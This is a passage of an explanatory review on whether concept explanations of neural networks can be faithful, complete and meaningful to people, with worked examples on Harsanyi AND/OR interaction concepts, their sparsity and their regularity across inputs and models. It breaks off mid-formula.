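# Can concept explanations of neural networks be faithful, complete and meaningful to people at once?

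## What does it mean for a concept explanation to be faithful, complete and meaningful?

A concept explanation describes what a neural network computes in terms of concepts, such as "bed", "stripes" or "police logo", instead of single pixels, words or neurons. People want it to reproduce the network's output, include everything the output depends on, and use concepts they recognise. Researchers often conflate these demands, partly because they use "faithful" to mean at least three different things.

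### Classifiers, activations and masked inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many weights, which training adjusts. A network that outputs a class, such as the language of a sentence or the species of a tree, is a classifier. Neural networks compute their output through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neuron receives inputs of 2, −1 and 3, with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The products add up to −2.0, which an S-shaped curve turns into about 0.12. This result is the neuron's activation, which it passes to the next layer. A layer's activations are the list of its neurons' results for one input.

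The last layer gives each class a raw score, the logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations usually target the raw score, or something close to it, because contributions to it can add up to any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the logarithm of the odds of the correct class, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and about 2.2 at a probability of 0.9.

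An input variable is a unit of the input that the researcher keeps or masks as a whole. It can be a word, a patch of an image or an annotated part. For three-dimensional shapes made of 2,500 points each, Ren and colleagues treat "light" or "front wheel" as one variable. A masked sample is the input with some variables replaced by baseline values that stand for their absence, such as a grey patch or a placeholder word. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" mean "beginner" only together. Each of the five words can be kept or masked, so the sentence has $2^5 = 32$ versions, including the original and the one with every word masked.

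A concept vector is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. One layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, holds 512 activations for each of 49 overlapping patches of a picture, so each patch is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The value of a concept for a patch is the sum of the patch's activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the concept vector. A large value means that the patch lies close to the concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a review by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), describes one way to find such a direction from examples that people have labelled. The researcher fits a flat boundary between the activations of, say, striped and unstriped pictures, and takes the direction perpendicular to it.

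### Why people want concepts

The more common kind of explanation is a heat map that gives each pixel a weight. It shows where the important pixels are, but not what makes them important. The same review describes an experiment with pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a written caption at the bottom. One network relied on the caption and another on the object, and 50 people had to work out which was which. With heat maps, 52% of them got it right, about the same as guessing. With scores for human-labelled concepts, they were almost always right.

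Concepts can also reveal that a network relies on features nobody was looking for. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, grouped similar image fragments into concepts and found that the most important one for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They looked through 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. A heat map highlighting a player's chest would not have shown whether the shirt, the number or the body mattered.

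### The three demands

**Output fidelity** is how closely an explanation, applied by a stated rule, reproduces the network's output on a stated set of inputs. The rule is needed because a list of concepts is not yet a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call it a surrogate and write the total error as

$$\int d\big(\phi(X),\, s(E(X))\big)\, dX,$$

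where $\phi(X)$ is the network's output on input $X$, $E(X)$ the explanation, $s$ the surrogate that turns the explanation back into an output, and $d$ a measure of distance. In practice an average over test inputs replaces the integral. The result is a verdict on the concepts and the rule together, so the same concepts can do well under one rule and badly under another. Kumar and Ahuja want the rule to be as simple as possible, since it stands for the arithmetic that a reader has to do in their head to get from the explanation to the prediction. With a complicated surrogate, fidelity goes up and the reader is no wiser.

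How much of the model's output an explanation has to match is a separate choice. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) distinguish three grades in *UFO*: the scores of all classes on every possible image, the scores of all classes on a labelled test set, or only the top-scoring class on that set. They set the first grade aside as intractable.

**Completeness** is a weaker requirement. An explanation is complete if the values of its concepts are enough, under *some* rule, to recover the output. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the existence of a mapping from concept values back into the network's activations that leaves the prediction roughly intact, and builds a score on this idea. The mapping can be arbitrarily complicated and doesn't have to be shown to the user.

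Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and it does not increase evenly as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs are independent coin flips and whose output depends on whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can still only guess the output, so a set that lacks a single concept is no better than an empty set in this example.

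An explanation with near-perfect fidelity is also complete on the same inputs and for the same output, because completeness requires only that some rule reproduce the output from the concept values, and the explanation's stated rule does. A complete explanation can still have low fidelity, because it may state a bad rule even though a good one exists.

**Human meaningfulness** means that people can recognise a concept, name it consistently and use it to predict what the network does. People can have one of these abilities without the others. Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 participants six image fragments at a time, five from one concept and one intruder, and the participants picked out the intruder 99% of the time. When participants had to describe a concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. For one set of fragments, 19 people wrote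 "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They had probably all seen the same thing, but "person" and "face" would lead to different guesses about a picture of someone's back. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested the third ability by giving participants explanations of a model's outputs and then asking them to predict its results.

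A meaningful explanation can still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the forecast. They think this may be the worst case. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would not have needed it.

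### A bedroom with three concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues illustrate concept explanations with a network that recognises a bedroom by its bed and pillow. With an invented version that uses numbers, we can check the three demands by hand. Suppose the "bedroom" score starts at 0 and goes up by 2 if a bed and a pillow are both present, and by 1 if there is a window. Each of the three concepts can be present or absent, so there are eight kinds of picture.

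| Present in the picture | Network's score | Unnamed code | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| bed | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| pillow | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| window | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bed, pillow | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| bed, window | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| pillow, window | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| bed, pillow, window | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The exact rule, "2 for a bed with a pillow, 1 for a window", meets all three demands.

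Now suppose the explanation is a lookup table with only the two middle columns: code 5 gives 2, code 4 gives 3, and so on. It reproduces every score, so it has perfect fidelity and is complete, but a person who reads it doesn't know which pictures carry code 5. With enough pictures of code 5 to look at, that person might work out what they have in common and name the code, so meaningfulness can change without any change in the network. Yeh and colleagues write that if concepts score very high on completeness and still make no sense to people, the network's decisions may depend on things that are hard to explain.

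"The bed matters" is true and anyone can understand it, but it is incomplete. A picture with a bed can score 0, 1, 2 or 3, so no rule can recover the score from the bed alone.

The explanation in the last column uses the right three concepts but adds them up with a weight of 1 each. The concepts are meaningful, and they are complete because the exact rule uses the same three values. Yet the explanation is wrong in half the rows. For example, it gives a picture with only a bed 1 instead of 0. Adding more concepts would not help, because the only error is in how the explanation combines them.

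Whether an explanation is complete also depends on which output it explains. If the network answers "bedroom" whenever the score reaches 2, bed and pillow are enough to determine the answer without the window. They completely explain the label, but not the score. This matters in practice because the completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues counts correct labels.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

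Some researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the network's output on masked inputs. Ren and colleagues apply the word to sets of input variables whose effects add up to the output on every masked version of an input, and they explicitly set cognitive questions aside. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) uses the word the same way but notes that faithfulness in this sense does not mean explaining all the inference logic between all the input variables.

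Others test the match on natural inputs, such as the photographs in a test collection. The two tests can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose every photograph in a collection shows either both a bed and a pillow or neither. Then only four rows of the table occur, and the additive rule is exactly right on those four, but it fails when a grey patch covers the pillow. The masked test is stricter, but it is open to an objection that Kumar and Ahuja raise against tests that delete concepts and measure the change in output. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the data, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. In their proof, Ren and colleagues address this by assuming that the network works on partly hidden inputs, a condition they consider common.

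The third meaning is the oldest in ordinary speech and the hardest to test. Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and they add that nobody has a consistent formal definition of this. Matching a network's outputs does not establish that an explanation is faithful in this sense. Suppose a second bedroom network counts the bed and the pillow together, calls the count $n$, computes $n^2 - n$, and adds 1 if there is a window. It gives the same score as the first network on all eight rows, but by different arithmetic. If the pillow is partly hidden, so that its value is one half, their scores can differ. With the bed fully visible and no window, a network that doubles the product of bed and pillow gives 1, while the counting network gives 0.75.

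Authors nevertheless infer from matching outputs that an explanation describes a model's internal computation, sometimes within a paragraph. Qin and colleagues begin with a theorem that their explanation matches a language model's score on every masked input, and infer that the explanation's components can be considered the patterns that make up the model's "internal logic". This inference also assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption among those behind existing tests and leave open whether it is valid, but it is false in the bedroom example.

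*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that when language models explain themselves in words, tests that look only at outputs measure self-consistency, whatever their designers call them. Some tests also intervene inside the model. The one in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) perturbs a concept in the hidden activations and measures how much the output changes. This gives better evidence about the mechanism, but the evidence is still indirect. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and use proxies that rest on different assumptions. The term "output fidelity" covers the first two meanings, provided that the set of inputs is clear, but does not guarantee the third.

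The bedroom example was easy because its three concepts were given. In a trained network, somebody has to define what counts as a concept, and existing definitions start from different demands. Interaction concepts are defined through the network's output, as sets of input variables that affect it only when all of them are present. TCAV, the method of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), and network dissection, which matches single neurons to labelled concepts, start from concepts that people already have names for. Completeness-aware discovery searches the activations for directions that suffice for the prediction and that people might also recognise.

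## How do interaction concepts reproduce a network's output?

An interaction concept pairs a set of input variables with a number, its effect. The effect is what the set adds to the network's output score when all its variables are present, beyond what its smaller subsets already add. The economist John Harsanyi used such numbers in 1963 to describe what players in a game gain by cooperating. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied them to neural networks, treating words or image patches as the players and the output score as their payoff. Most later work comes from the same group, which Quanshi Zhang leads at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

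### The formula and a worked example

Let $v(x_T)$ be the network's output when the researcher keeps the variables in the set $T$ and masks all the others. The effect of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. The sum runs over all subsets of $S$, including $S$ itself and the empty set. An output counts positively if $T$ lacks an even number of the variables in $S$, and negatively if it lacks an odd number.

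This example uses the sentence "He is really a green hand", with "really", "green" and "hand" as the variables and an invented score for the meaning "beginner".

| Words kept | Score | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| really | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| green | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| hand | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| really, green | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| really, hand | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
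| green, hand | 2 | 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 2 |
| really, green, hand | 4 | 4 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 1 |

Three effects differ from zero: 1 for "really", 2 for "green" with "hand", and 1 for all three words together. They add up to 4, the score of the full sentence. The effect in the last row is what remains of that score after subtracting 1 for "really" and 2 for "green" with "hand", and it appears only when all three words are present. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) defines the effect this way, as a set's score minus the effects of all its smaller subsets. The two definitions give the same numbers.

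The interaction effects contain more information than the better-known Shapley values, which give each variable a single share of the output. A variable's Shapley value is the total it receives when each interaction's effect is split equally among its members. Here "really" gets 1 + 1/3, and "green" and "hand" each get 2/2 + 1/3, so all three words have a Shapley value of 4/3. These equal values don't show that "really" has an effect on its own while "green" has none without "hand". Someone who used them to predict the score of "green" alone would get 4/3 instead of 0.

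### Why the effects always add up

Universal matching is the property that, for every set $S$ of kept variables,

$$v(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

To prove it, Ren, Li and colleagues replace each $I(T)$ by its formula and count how often a given output $v(x_L)$ turns up on the right-hand side. It turns up once for every set $T$ that contains $L$ and lies within $S$, with a plus or a minus sign according to how many variables $T$ has beyond those in $L$. If $S$ has $k$ more variables than $L$, there are $\binom{k}{m}$ such sets with $m$ extra variables. The total weight of $v(x_L)$ is therefore

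$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{k}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^k,$$

which is 0 whenever $k$ is at least 1. The only output that survives is the one with $k = 0$, which is $v(x_S)$ itself. In the example, the score of 2 for "green hand" enters the effect of that pair with a plus and the effect of all three words with a minus, so it drops out of the sum for the full sentence.

No other set of effects matches every masked output. The score with everything masked fixes the effect of the empty set. The score with only "really" unmasked then fixes the effect of "really", because nothing else in that equation is unknown. After the single words, each pair has one equation and one unknown, and so on up to the full set. Ren, Li and colleagues write this out as an induction on the size of the set. The uniqueness holds among explanations that add up the effects of ANDs, meaning sets that count only when all their members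 are present, so it doesn't show that ANDs are the right building blocks.

The proof does not require $v$ to be a neural network. If we filled the score column of the table with random numbers, the formula would still produce eight effects that match all eight scores. With all $2^n$ effects, universal matching is an identity for any function of the masked versions. Like a lookup table, the explanation then has perfect output fidelity but contains as many numbers as the outputs it explains.

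Ren, Li and colleagues measured the mean squared gap between explanation and output over all masked versions of the input. For one five-layer network trained on data about television news, the gap was about $10^{-11}$ with interactions and about 131 with Shapley values. The gap with interactions is rounding error, while the gap with Shapley values is to be expected, because they have only one number per variable to fit $2^n$ outputs.

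In their other test, they took functions with known ANDs, such as $y = x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$, and compared the strongest interactions with the sets in the formula. For the functions themselves the overlap was 1.00, as uniqueness requires for a sum of ANDs. They then trained two small networks to imitate functions built from ANDs and ORs. Here the test could have failed, but the overlap was 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for an older interaction index. So when a network has learned a function made of such patterns, the strongest interactions closely match them. The test doesn't show whether a network trained on photographs or text computes such patterns.

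The empirical claim is that the effects are sparse in real networks, meaning that almost all of them are close to zero. A short list of effects then reproduces the outputs nearly as well as the full list, which would not be possible if the outputs were random, like a table of dice rolls.

### Patches of sky and the need for ORs

Some simple patterns look hopelessly complicated when one writes them as ANDs. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises sky from any one of several blue patches. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise. Each patch alone has an effect of 1. With both visible these would add up to 2, so the pair needs an effect of −1 to bring the score back to 1. For $m$ patches, the same correction has to go on at every level:

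$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-x_i) = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} (-1)^{|S|+1} \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if not. Every non-empty set of patches gets an effect of +1 or −1, which makes $2^m - 1$ interactions. Three patches need 7 and ten patches need 1,023. All have the same absolute size, so no threshold can separate important ones from negligible ones. A person would describe the whole thing as "any blue patch will do".

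The remedy is to allow ORs as well. An OR interaction contributes its effect when at least one of its variables is present, and the sky then takes a single interaction. Li and Zhang introduced the combined model in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023). As Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, describe the procedure, it splits every masked output into two parts,

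$$v(x_L) = \underbrace{\left(\tfrac{1}{2}v(x_L) + \gamma_L\right)}_{\text{for the ANDs}} + \underbrace{\left(\tfrac{1}{2}v(x_L) - \gamma_L\right)}_{\text{for the ORs}},$$

with one adjustable number $\gamma_L$ for each masked version. The AND effects follow from the first part by Harsanyi's formula. The OR effects follow from the second part by a mirror image of it,

$$I^{\text{or}}(T) = -\sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v^{\text{or}}(x_{N \setminus L}),$$

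where $N$ is the set of all variables, so that the researcher masks the variables in $L$ instead of keeping them. The two parts together match the output whatever the values of $\gamma_L$, which leaves the researcher free to choose them for brevity. The procedure picks the values that minimise the sum of the absolute effects. This is the idea behind LASSO, a statistical technique that pushes small coefficients to zero. For two patches of sky, the single OR has a total of 1 and the three ANDs have a total of 3, so the OR wins. For "green hand" it goes the other way: one AND of 2 beats the equivalent 2 for "green", 2 for "hand" and −2 for "green or hand".

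With both AND and OR effects allowed, there are $2^{n+1}$ possible effects but still only $2^n$ outputs, so infinitely many lists of effects match the outputs perfectly and the uniqueness proof no longer applies. Half an OR plus half of the three ANDs reproduces the outputs in the sky example just as well as the full OR or the full three ANDs. The method chooses among these lists by favoring short ones, but it is impossible to tell from the outputs whether the network does something resembling an OR or three ANDs.

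If a short list of effects comes close to reproducing a trained network's outputs, that is a finding about the outputs, and the sparsity does not come from the procedure alone. A list of, say, 80 non-zero effects can produce only a small fraction of all possible tables of 1,024 outputs. Matching a table of random numbers exactly would almost certainly take as many effects as there are outputs, with or without ORs.

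### How short the list is

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) made the broadest measurements here, in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They extracted AND and OR interactions from four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), from language models in the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families with up to about 14 billion weights, and from PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes. The inputs were 1,000 photographs and 100 sentences, with 10 variables each, and 100 3D motorbike shapes, with 9 variables each.

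Ten variables give 2,048 possible effects. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input, and sparsity stayed fairly stable across model sizes. Zhang, Ren and Lou count an interaction as salient if its effect exceeds 2% of the average change in output between a fully masked and an unmasked input. For language models, Ren, Gao and colleagues use a threshold of 5% of the largest effect on the same input, so counts from the two papers are not directly comparable.

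Zhang, Ren and Lou then kept only the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant to make up for the average error, and predicted the output on every masked version. The predictions accounted for 99.7% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.997 ± 0.002 across models). This is a strong result, but 100 is more than the average number of salient interactions in any of the models, so the list for a typical input includes effects below the threshold. It is fairer to compare the list with the 1,024 outputs it replaces than with the 2,048 possible effects, which makes it about a tenth as long. For the motorbikes, with 512 outputs, it is about a fifth as long. The $R^2$ also pools many inputs, so it can stay high even if the predictions are poor for a few of them.

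Qin and colleagues found a very small error with the top 3% or 5% of interactions, but even a small percentage can be a long list. One of their test questions, about which animal does not lay eggs, has 13 words as variables and therefore 16,384 possible effects. The top 3% would be about 490 effects.

Training affects sparsity, which suggests that sparsity doesn't come only from the method. Ren, Li and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whose training inputs included small changes designed to cause mistakes. The adversarially trained networks needed fewer interactions to account for the same share of the output. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues followed several language models through fine-tuning, which is further training on sample answers. In a short early phase, for example the first 1,000 steps, the models mostly lost interactions whose positive and negative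 effects cancelled out. As training continued and the models began to overfit, they gained many new such interactions, often with many variables.

### Why most effects might be small

Zhang, Ren and Lou also try to explain sparsity mathematically. They start from the average output over all masked versions with exactly $k$ variables visible. In the "green hand" example these averages are 0, 1/3, 4/3 and 4 for $k$ from 0 to 3. The argument requires two properties of such a sequence:

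- Monotonicity: the average output rises as more variables become visible.
- Smoothness: the size of the rise changes by at most $C/n$ from one step to the next, where $C$ is a constant and $n$ is the number of variables.

Both are plausible for a network that works well, because a classifier should become more confident as more of the picture is shown, and averaging over many masks reduces the effect of unusual cases.

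The step from there to a short list is a matter of budgets. If the absolute effects on an input add up to 10, and a salient effect has to be at least 0.2, there can't be more than 50 salient effects. So it is enough to limit the total. The averages depend only on the sum of the single-variable effects, the sum of the pair effects, and so on. Zhang, Ren and Lou compute the smallest absolute total $M$ of these sums that reproduces the averages, and arrive at the bound

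$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the threshold for a salient effect. The factor $\eta$, between 0 and 1, enters because effects can cancel. A pair with +5 and another with −5 contribute nothing to the sum for pairs, but they are two large effects all the same. An $\eta$ close to 1 means little cancellation, and an $\eta$ close to 0 means that the averages reveal almost nothing about the total.

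The bound then depends on $\eta$, which the theory does not determine. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured it on interactions they had already extracted. The mean was 0.376 for the language models and 0.247 for the image classifiers, and $\eta$ exceeded 0.1 on about 97% and 87% of the inputs, respectively. At a value of 0.247, cancellation makes the bound about four times as large as it would be without any. But measuring $\eta$ requires the sum of all the absolute effects, and anyone who has those effects can count the large ones directly. They also estimate the typical size of $M$ from random draws, reporting the 95th percentile over 10,000 sequences that satisfy both conditions. The bound therefore serves more to explain why sparsity is common than to guarantee it for a given network and input. If the averages are well behaved, many effects can be large only if they cancel.

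Ren, Gao and colleagues presented a forerunner of this argument in 2024. Their proof covers only ANDs and has three conditions. First, no interaction may involve more than a certain number of variables, which is reasonable because an AND of 100 words would vanish as soon as one of them was missing. Second, the average output has to rise with the number of visible variables. Third, masking variables must not reduce the average output too sharply: if only half the visible variables remain, at least $(1/2)^p$ of the average output has to remain. On three language models, $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5.

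They checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences with 10 variables each. Depending on the model, 85% to 90% of the sentences met the rising-averages condition. The proof allowed 184 to 293 salient interactions on average, and the models had 29 to 51. The sentences that broke the condition had more, 43 to 80 on average, but still few out of 1,024 possible interactions. So the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. The number of salient interactions also varied widely between sentences, with a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 52 for one model.

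Ren, Gao and colleagues list cases in which sparsity fails, such as outputs that follow a sine wave or depend on whether a count is odd or even. Noise is the most relevant case in practice. An effect of ten variables is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so if each output has a small independent error, the error of the effect is 32 times as large. The AND-OR procedure can learn a small correction to each output that removes such noise, but the concepts then match the network's outputs within a tolerance instead of exactly.

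### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers one number per input. For a classifier, this is usually the log odds of the correct class, and another class needs its own list of interactions. For a language model, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues define a score for a whole sequence of words but analyse only the first token of the response. Whether two clues interact also depends on the scale used for the output. Suppose the log odds start at 0, each clue alone raises them by 2, and both together raise them by 4. On that scale the clues don't interact. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither clue, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, and Harsanyi's formula then gives the pair an effect of −0.28.

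The list of interactions also applies to only one input. Ren, Li and colleagues point out that a set of pixels can form a head in a picture of a cat and nothing in particular in a picture of a bus. The interactions therefore have to be extracted again for each new photograph, though some recur across inputs and models. The $2^n$ masked samples are all versions of the same photograph with different parts masked (1,024 versions when $n = 10$), so they are a less varied test than their number may suggest.

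Even for a single photograph, the explanation may leave out most of the picture. Zhang, Ren and Lou divide an early layer's activations into 25 blocks and choose the 10 with the largest average activation. The other 15 stay visible in every masked version, as a fixed background. For sentences, they select meaningful phrases by hand. The background's contribution is included in the output when all the chosen variables are masked, or in the effects of those variables, and the list does not show which part of the background was responsible.

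Qin and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2024 proof, show that the background can matter a lot. They changed a detail of the prompt around a multiple-choice question, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and extracted the interactions again. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even where the model's output stayed the same. The effect of "lay" with "eggs" only went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together went from 0.52 to −0.06.

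They take this as evidence of hidden instability in the model. Some of the masked outputs must have changed, because the effects are computed from them. But accumulated noise could also explain part of the result. An effect of four variables is a signed sum of 16 outputs, so small independent shifts in each would make it move four times as much as a single output. Qin and colleagues found that interactions with many variables were the most sensitive, which is consistent with both explanations.

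Masking may also give the network values that no natural picture, sentence or object would produce. To mask part of a photograph, Zhang, Ren and Lou overwrite a block of activations with a fixed vector. For sentences they replace the numbers that represent a word, and for motorbikes they move all the points of a part to the centre of the shape. Universal matching does not guard against this problem, because the identity holds however strangely the network behaves on masked inputs. If a network responds to a blanked block as if it were an object, the effects will reproduce that response faithfully.

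The effects also depend on the baseline values used to represent absent inputs. For example, a network's score might be a person's income in thousands. For someone who earns 50, income has an effect of 50 if the baseline is 0, but no effect if the baseline is the average income and that average is also 50. Both explanations match the network's output exactly. Researchers commonly use zero or the mean as the baseline, and Ren, Li and colleagues write that the best choice is an open problem.

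They also adjust the baselines to shorten the list of strong effects. They start from the mean of each variable and minimise the sum of the absolute effects, moving each baseline by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. They call this the safest way to shorten the list because the effects still match the network's output exactly. On 20 samples of the television data, the number of strong effects usually fell. Although the adjustment is small, part of the sparsity then comes from a choice about what counts as absent, and the exact match doesn't show whether that choice is sensible or just convenient.

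Matching the network's outputs on masked inputs also doesn't show how the network computes them. Zhang, Ren and Lou regard interactions as a product of the whole network and do not locate them in particular neurons. They concede that AND-OR interactions are only one possible representation, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Their position is more careful than that of Ren, Li and colleagues, who claim that a matching explanation "encodes the same logic" as the network.

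### The cost of exact effects

An exact calculation needs the network's output on every masked version of the input. Ten variables take 1,024 runs, 20 take about a million, and 25 take more than 33 million. When Zhang, Ren and Lou tested their two conditions on image classifiers, they considered the 25 blocks too many to compute and merged neighbouring ones until 13 variables were left. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that computing all the interactions of one input takes 30 to 50 seconds, and argue that fewer than ten salient pieces of text are often enough for a language model.

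Merging variables saves time but loses detail. If "green hand" becomes a single variable, the worked example has only two variables and four masked versions. The effects are then 1 for "really", 2 for "green hand" and 1 for both. They still add up to 4, but the explanation no longer shows that "green" needs "hand".

Chen, Lou and colleagues avoid the masked runs by building the network out of interactions. In their HarsanyiNet, each internal unit has its own set of input variables and switches off if any of them is masked, and the output is a weighted sum of the units. A single run then gives all the interactions' effects. The interactions are also parts of the network's mechanism, which matching its output alone could not establish. The method does not work on networks already trained in the ordinary way.

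For existing networks, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues point to three algorithms from researchers outside the Shanghai group. By their account, the Sparse Möbius Transform reduces the number of steps from $2^n$ to the order of $nK\log n$ if only $K$ interactions are salient. For 25 variables and 100 salient interactions, that is roughly 12,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. SPEX (2025) searches for the important interactions in long inputs to language models, and ProxySPEX (2025) speeds up the search by first fitting a fast approximation of the model's behaviour around the input.

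The saving assumes that the interactions are sparse. The measurements above support this for 9 or 10 variables that the researchers selected, often because they were the most active or meaningful. With hundreds of variables, researchers cannot run every masked version, so they have to estimate both the sparsity and the match from a sample of masks.

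## Do interaction concepts mean anything to people?

The researchers who developed interaction concepts have doubts about whether they mean anything to people. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) consider whether the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum come out right, rather than patterns the network has learned. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that no theory ensures that the definition fits concepts in human cognition, and they don't think it fits exactly.

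Zhou, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a small ball and a large ball in a picture, which people recognise about equally easily. But if every pixel is an input variable, the small ball is an interaction among a few variables and the large one among very many, because the network has to check that all the pixels have the same colour. The number of variables in an interaction, which the group uses to measure complexity, is therefore a poor guide to how hard the interaction is for a person to grasp. According to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, theory can't close this gap because nobody can write down an exact mathematical definition of a concept in human cognition.

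The group's response is to test whether interactions behave regularly, which doesn't require any human judgement.

### Three tests of regularity

Li and Zhang argue that if a network has learned a concept, the same set of variables should appear in many inputs and in other networks trained for the same task, and it should usually push the output in the same direction.

To test transfer between inputs, the researcher lists the salient interactions of every sample in a class and puts the $k$ most frequent ones into a dictionary $D_k$. The score is the average share of a sample's salient interactions that the dictionary contains,

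$$\rho(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}\right],$$

where $\Omega_x$ is the set of salient interactions of sample $x$. Zhang, Ren and Lou ran this test on 50 photographs of faces with glasses from the CelebA collection and on 100 three-dimensional motorbikes from the ShapeNet collection, with nine variables each. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions on the faces and 68.7% on the motorbikes. In 2023, Li and Zhang had found that 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80%.

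Zhang, Ren and Lou don't report what coverage to expect by chance. Beating a random dictionary would be too easy, since 100 of the 1,022 AND and OR interactions that nine variables allow would cover only about 10%. A dictionary of 100 can hold all nine single parts and all 36 pairs, each as an AND and as an OR, because these fill at most 90 places. If a network relied mainly on single parts and pairs, coverage would be high even if it used different ones for every input. Zhang, Ren and Lou also measure coverage on the same samples that supplied the dictionary. Some of the 83.0% must come from these two advantages, but the figure alone doesn't show how much.

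The test of transfer between networks does have a baseline. Li and Zhang computed the share of one network's salient interactions that were also salient in a second network for the same input. This share rose from about 50% to 95% as they raised the salience threshold for the first network, while random sets of the same size usually shared less than 5%. The strongest interactions are therefore clearly not accidents of a single training run. For example, two VGG-13 networks that recognise a handwritten "3" shared 61% of the interactions with effects above 5% of the largest, and 95% of those above 30%.

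Zhang, Ren and Lou compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama model, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen model. The two language models in each pair shared a high proportion of their interactions, especially those involving one or two words or phrases. The conditions favoured agreement, because both models in a pair received the same prompt and had to give the highest probability to the same next token.

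A comparison of two VGG-16 networks trained on separate halves of one image collection was less favourable. Over 70% of the effect of single-variable interactions in the first network also appeared in the second, but for six-variable interactions the share was only about 33%. Across all sizes, the second network shared 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative ones, so more than half of the total effect was specific to one network, even though the two had the same design and similar training images.

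Even two extractions from the same network can disagree. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, the researchers explained the language model BERT twice on the same sentence, starting the search for the split between ANDs and ORs from different values. Because the AND-OR method is ambiguous, only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions were the same. A reader who had made sense of the first list would have had to interpret a mostly different second one. The researchers conclude that it isn't enough for a short list of interactions to match the network's outputs, and propose extracting interactions from several networks together and trusting the ones they share.

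The last test concerns direction. If an interaction $S$ is salient in several samples of a class, and raises the score in $m^+$ of them and lowers it in $m^-$, its discrimination power is

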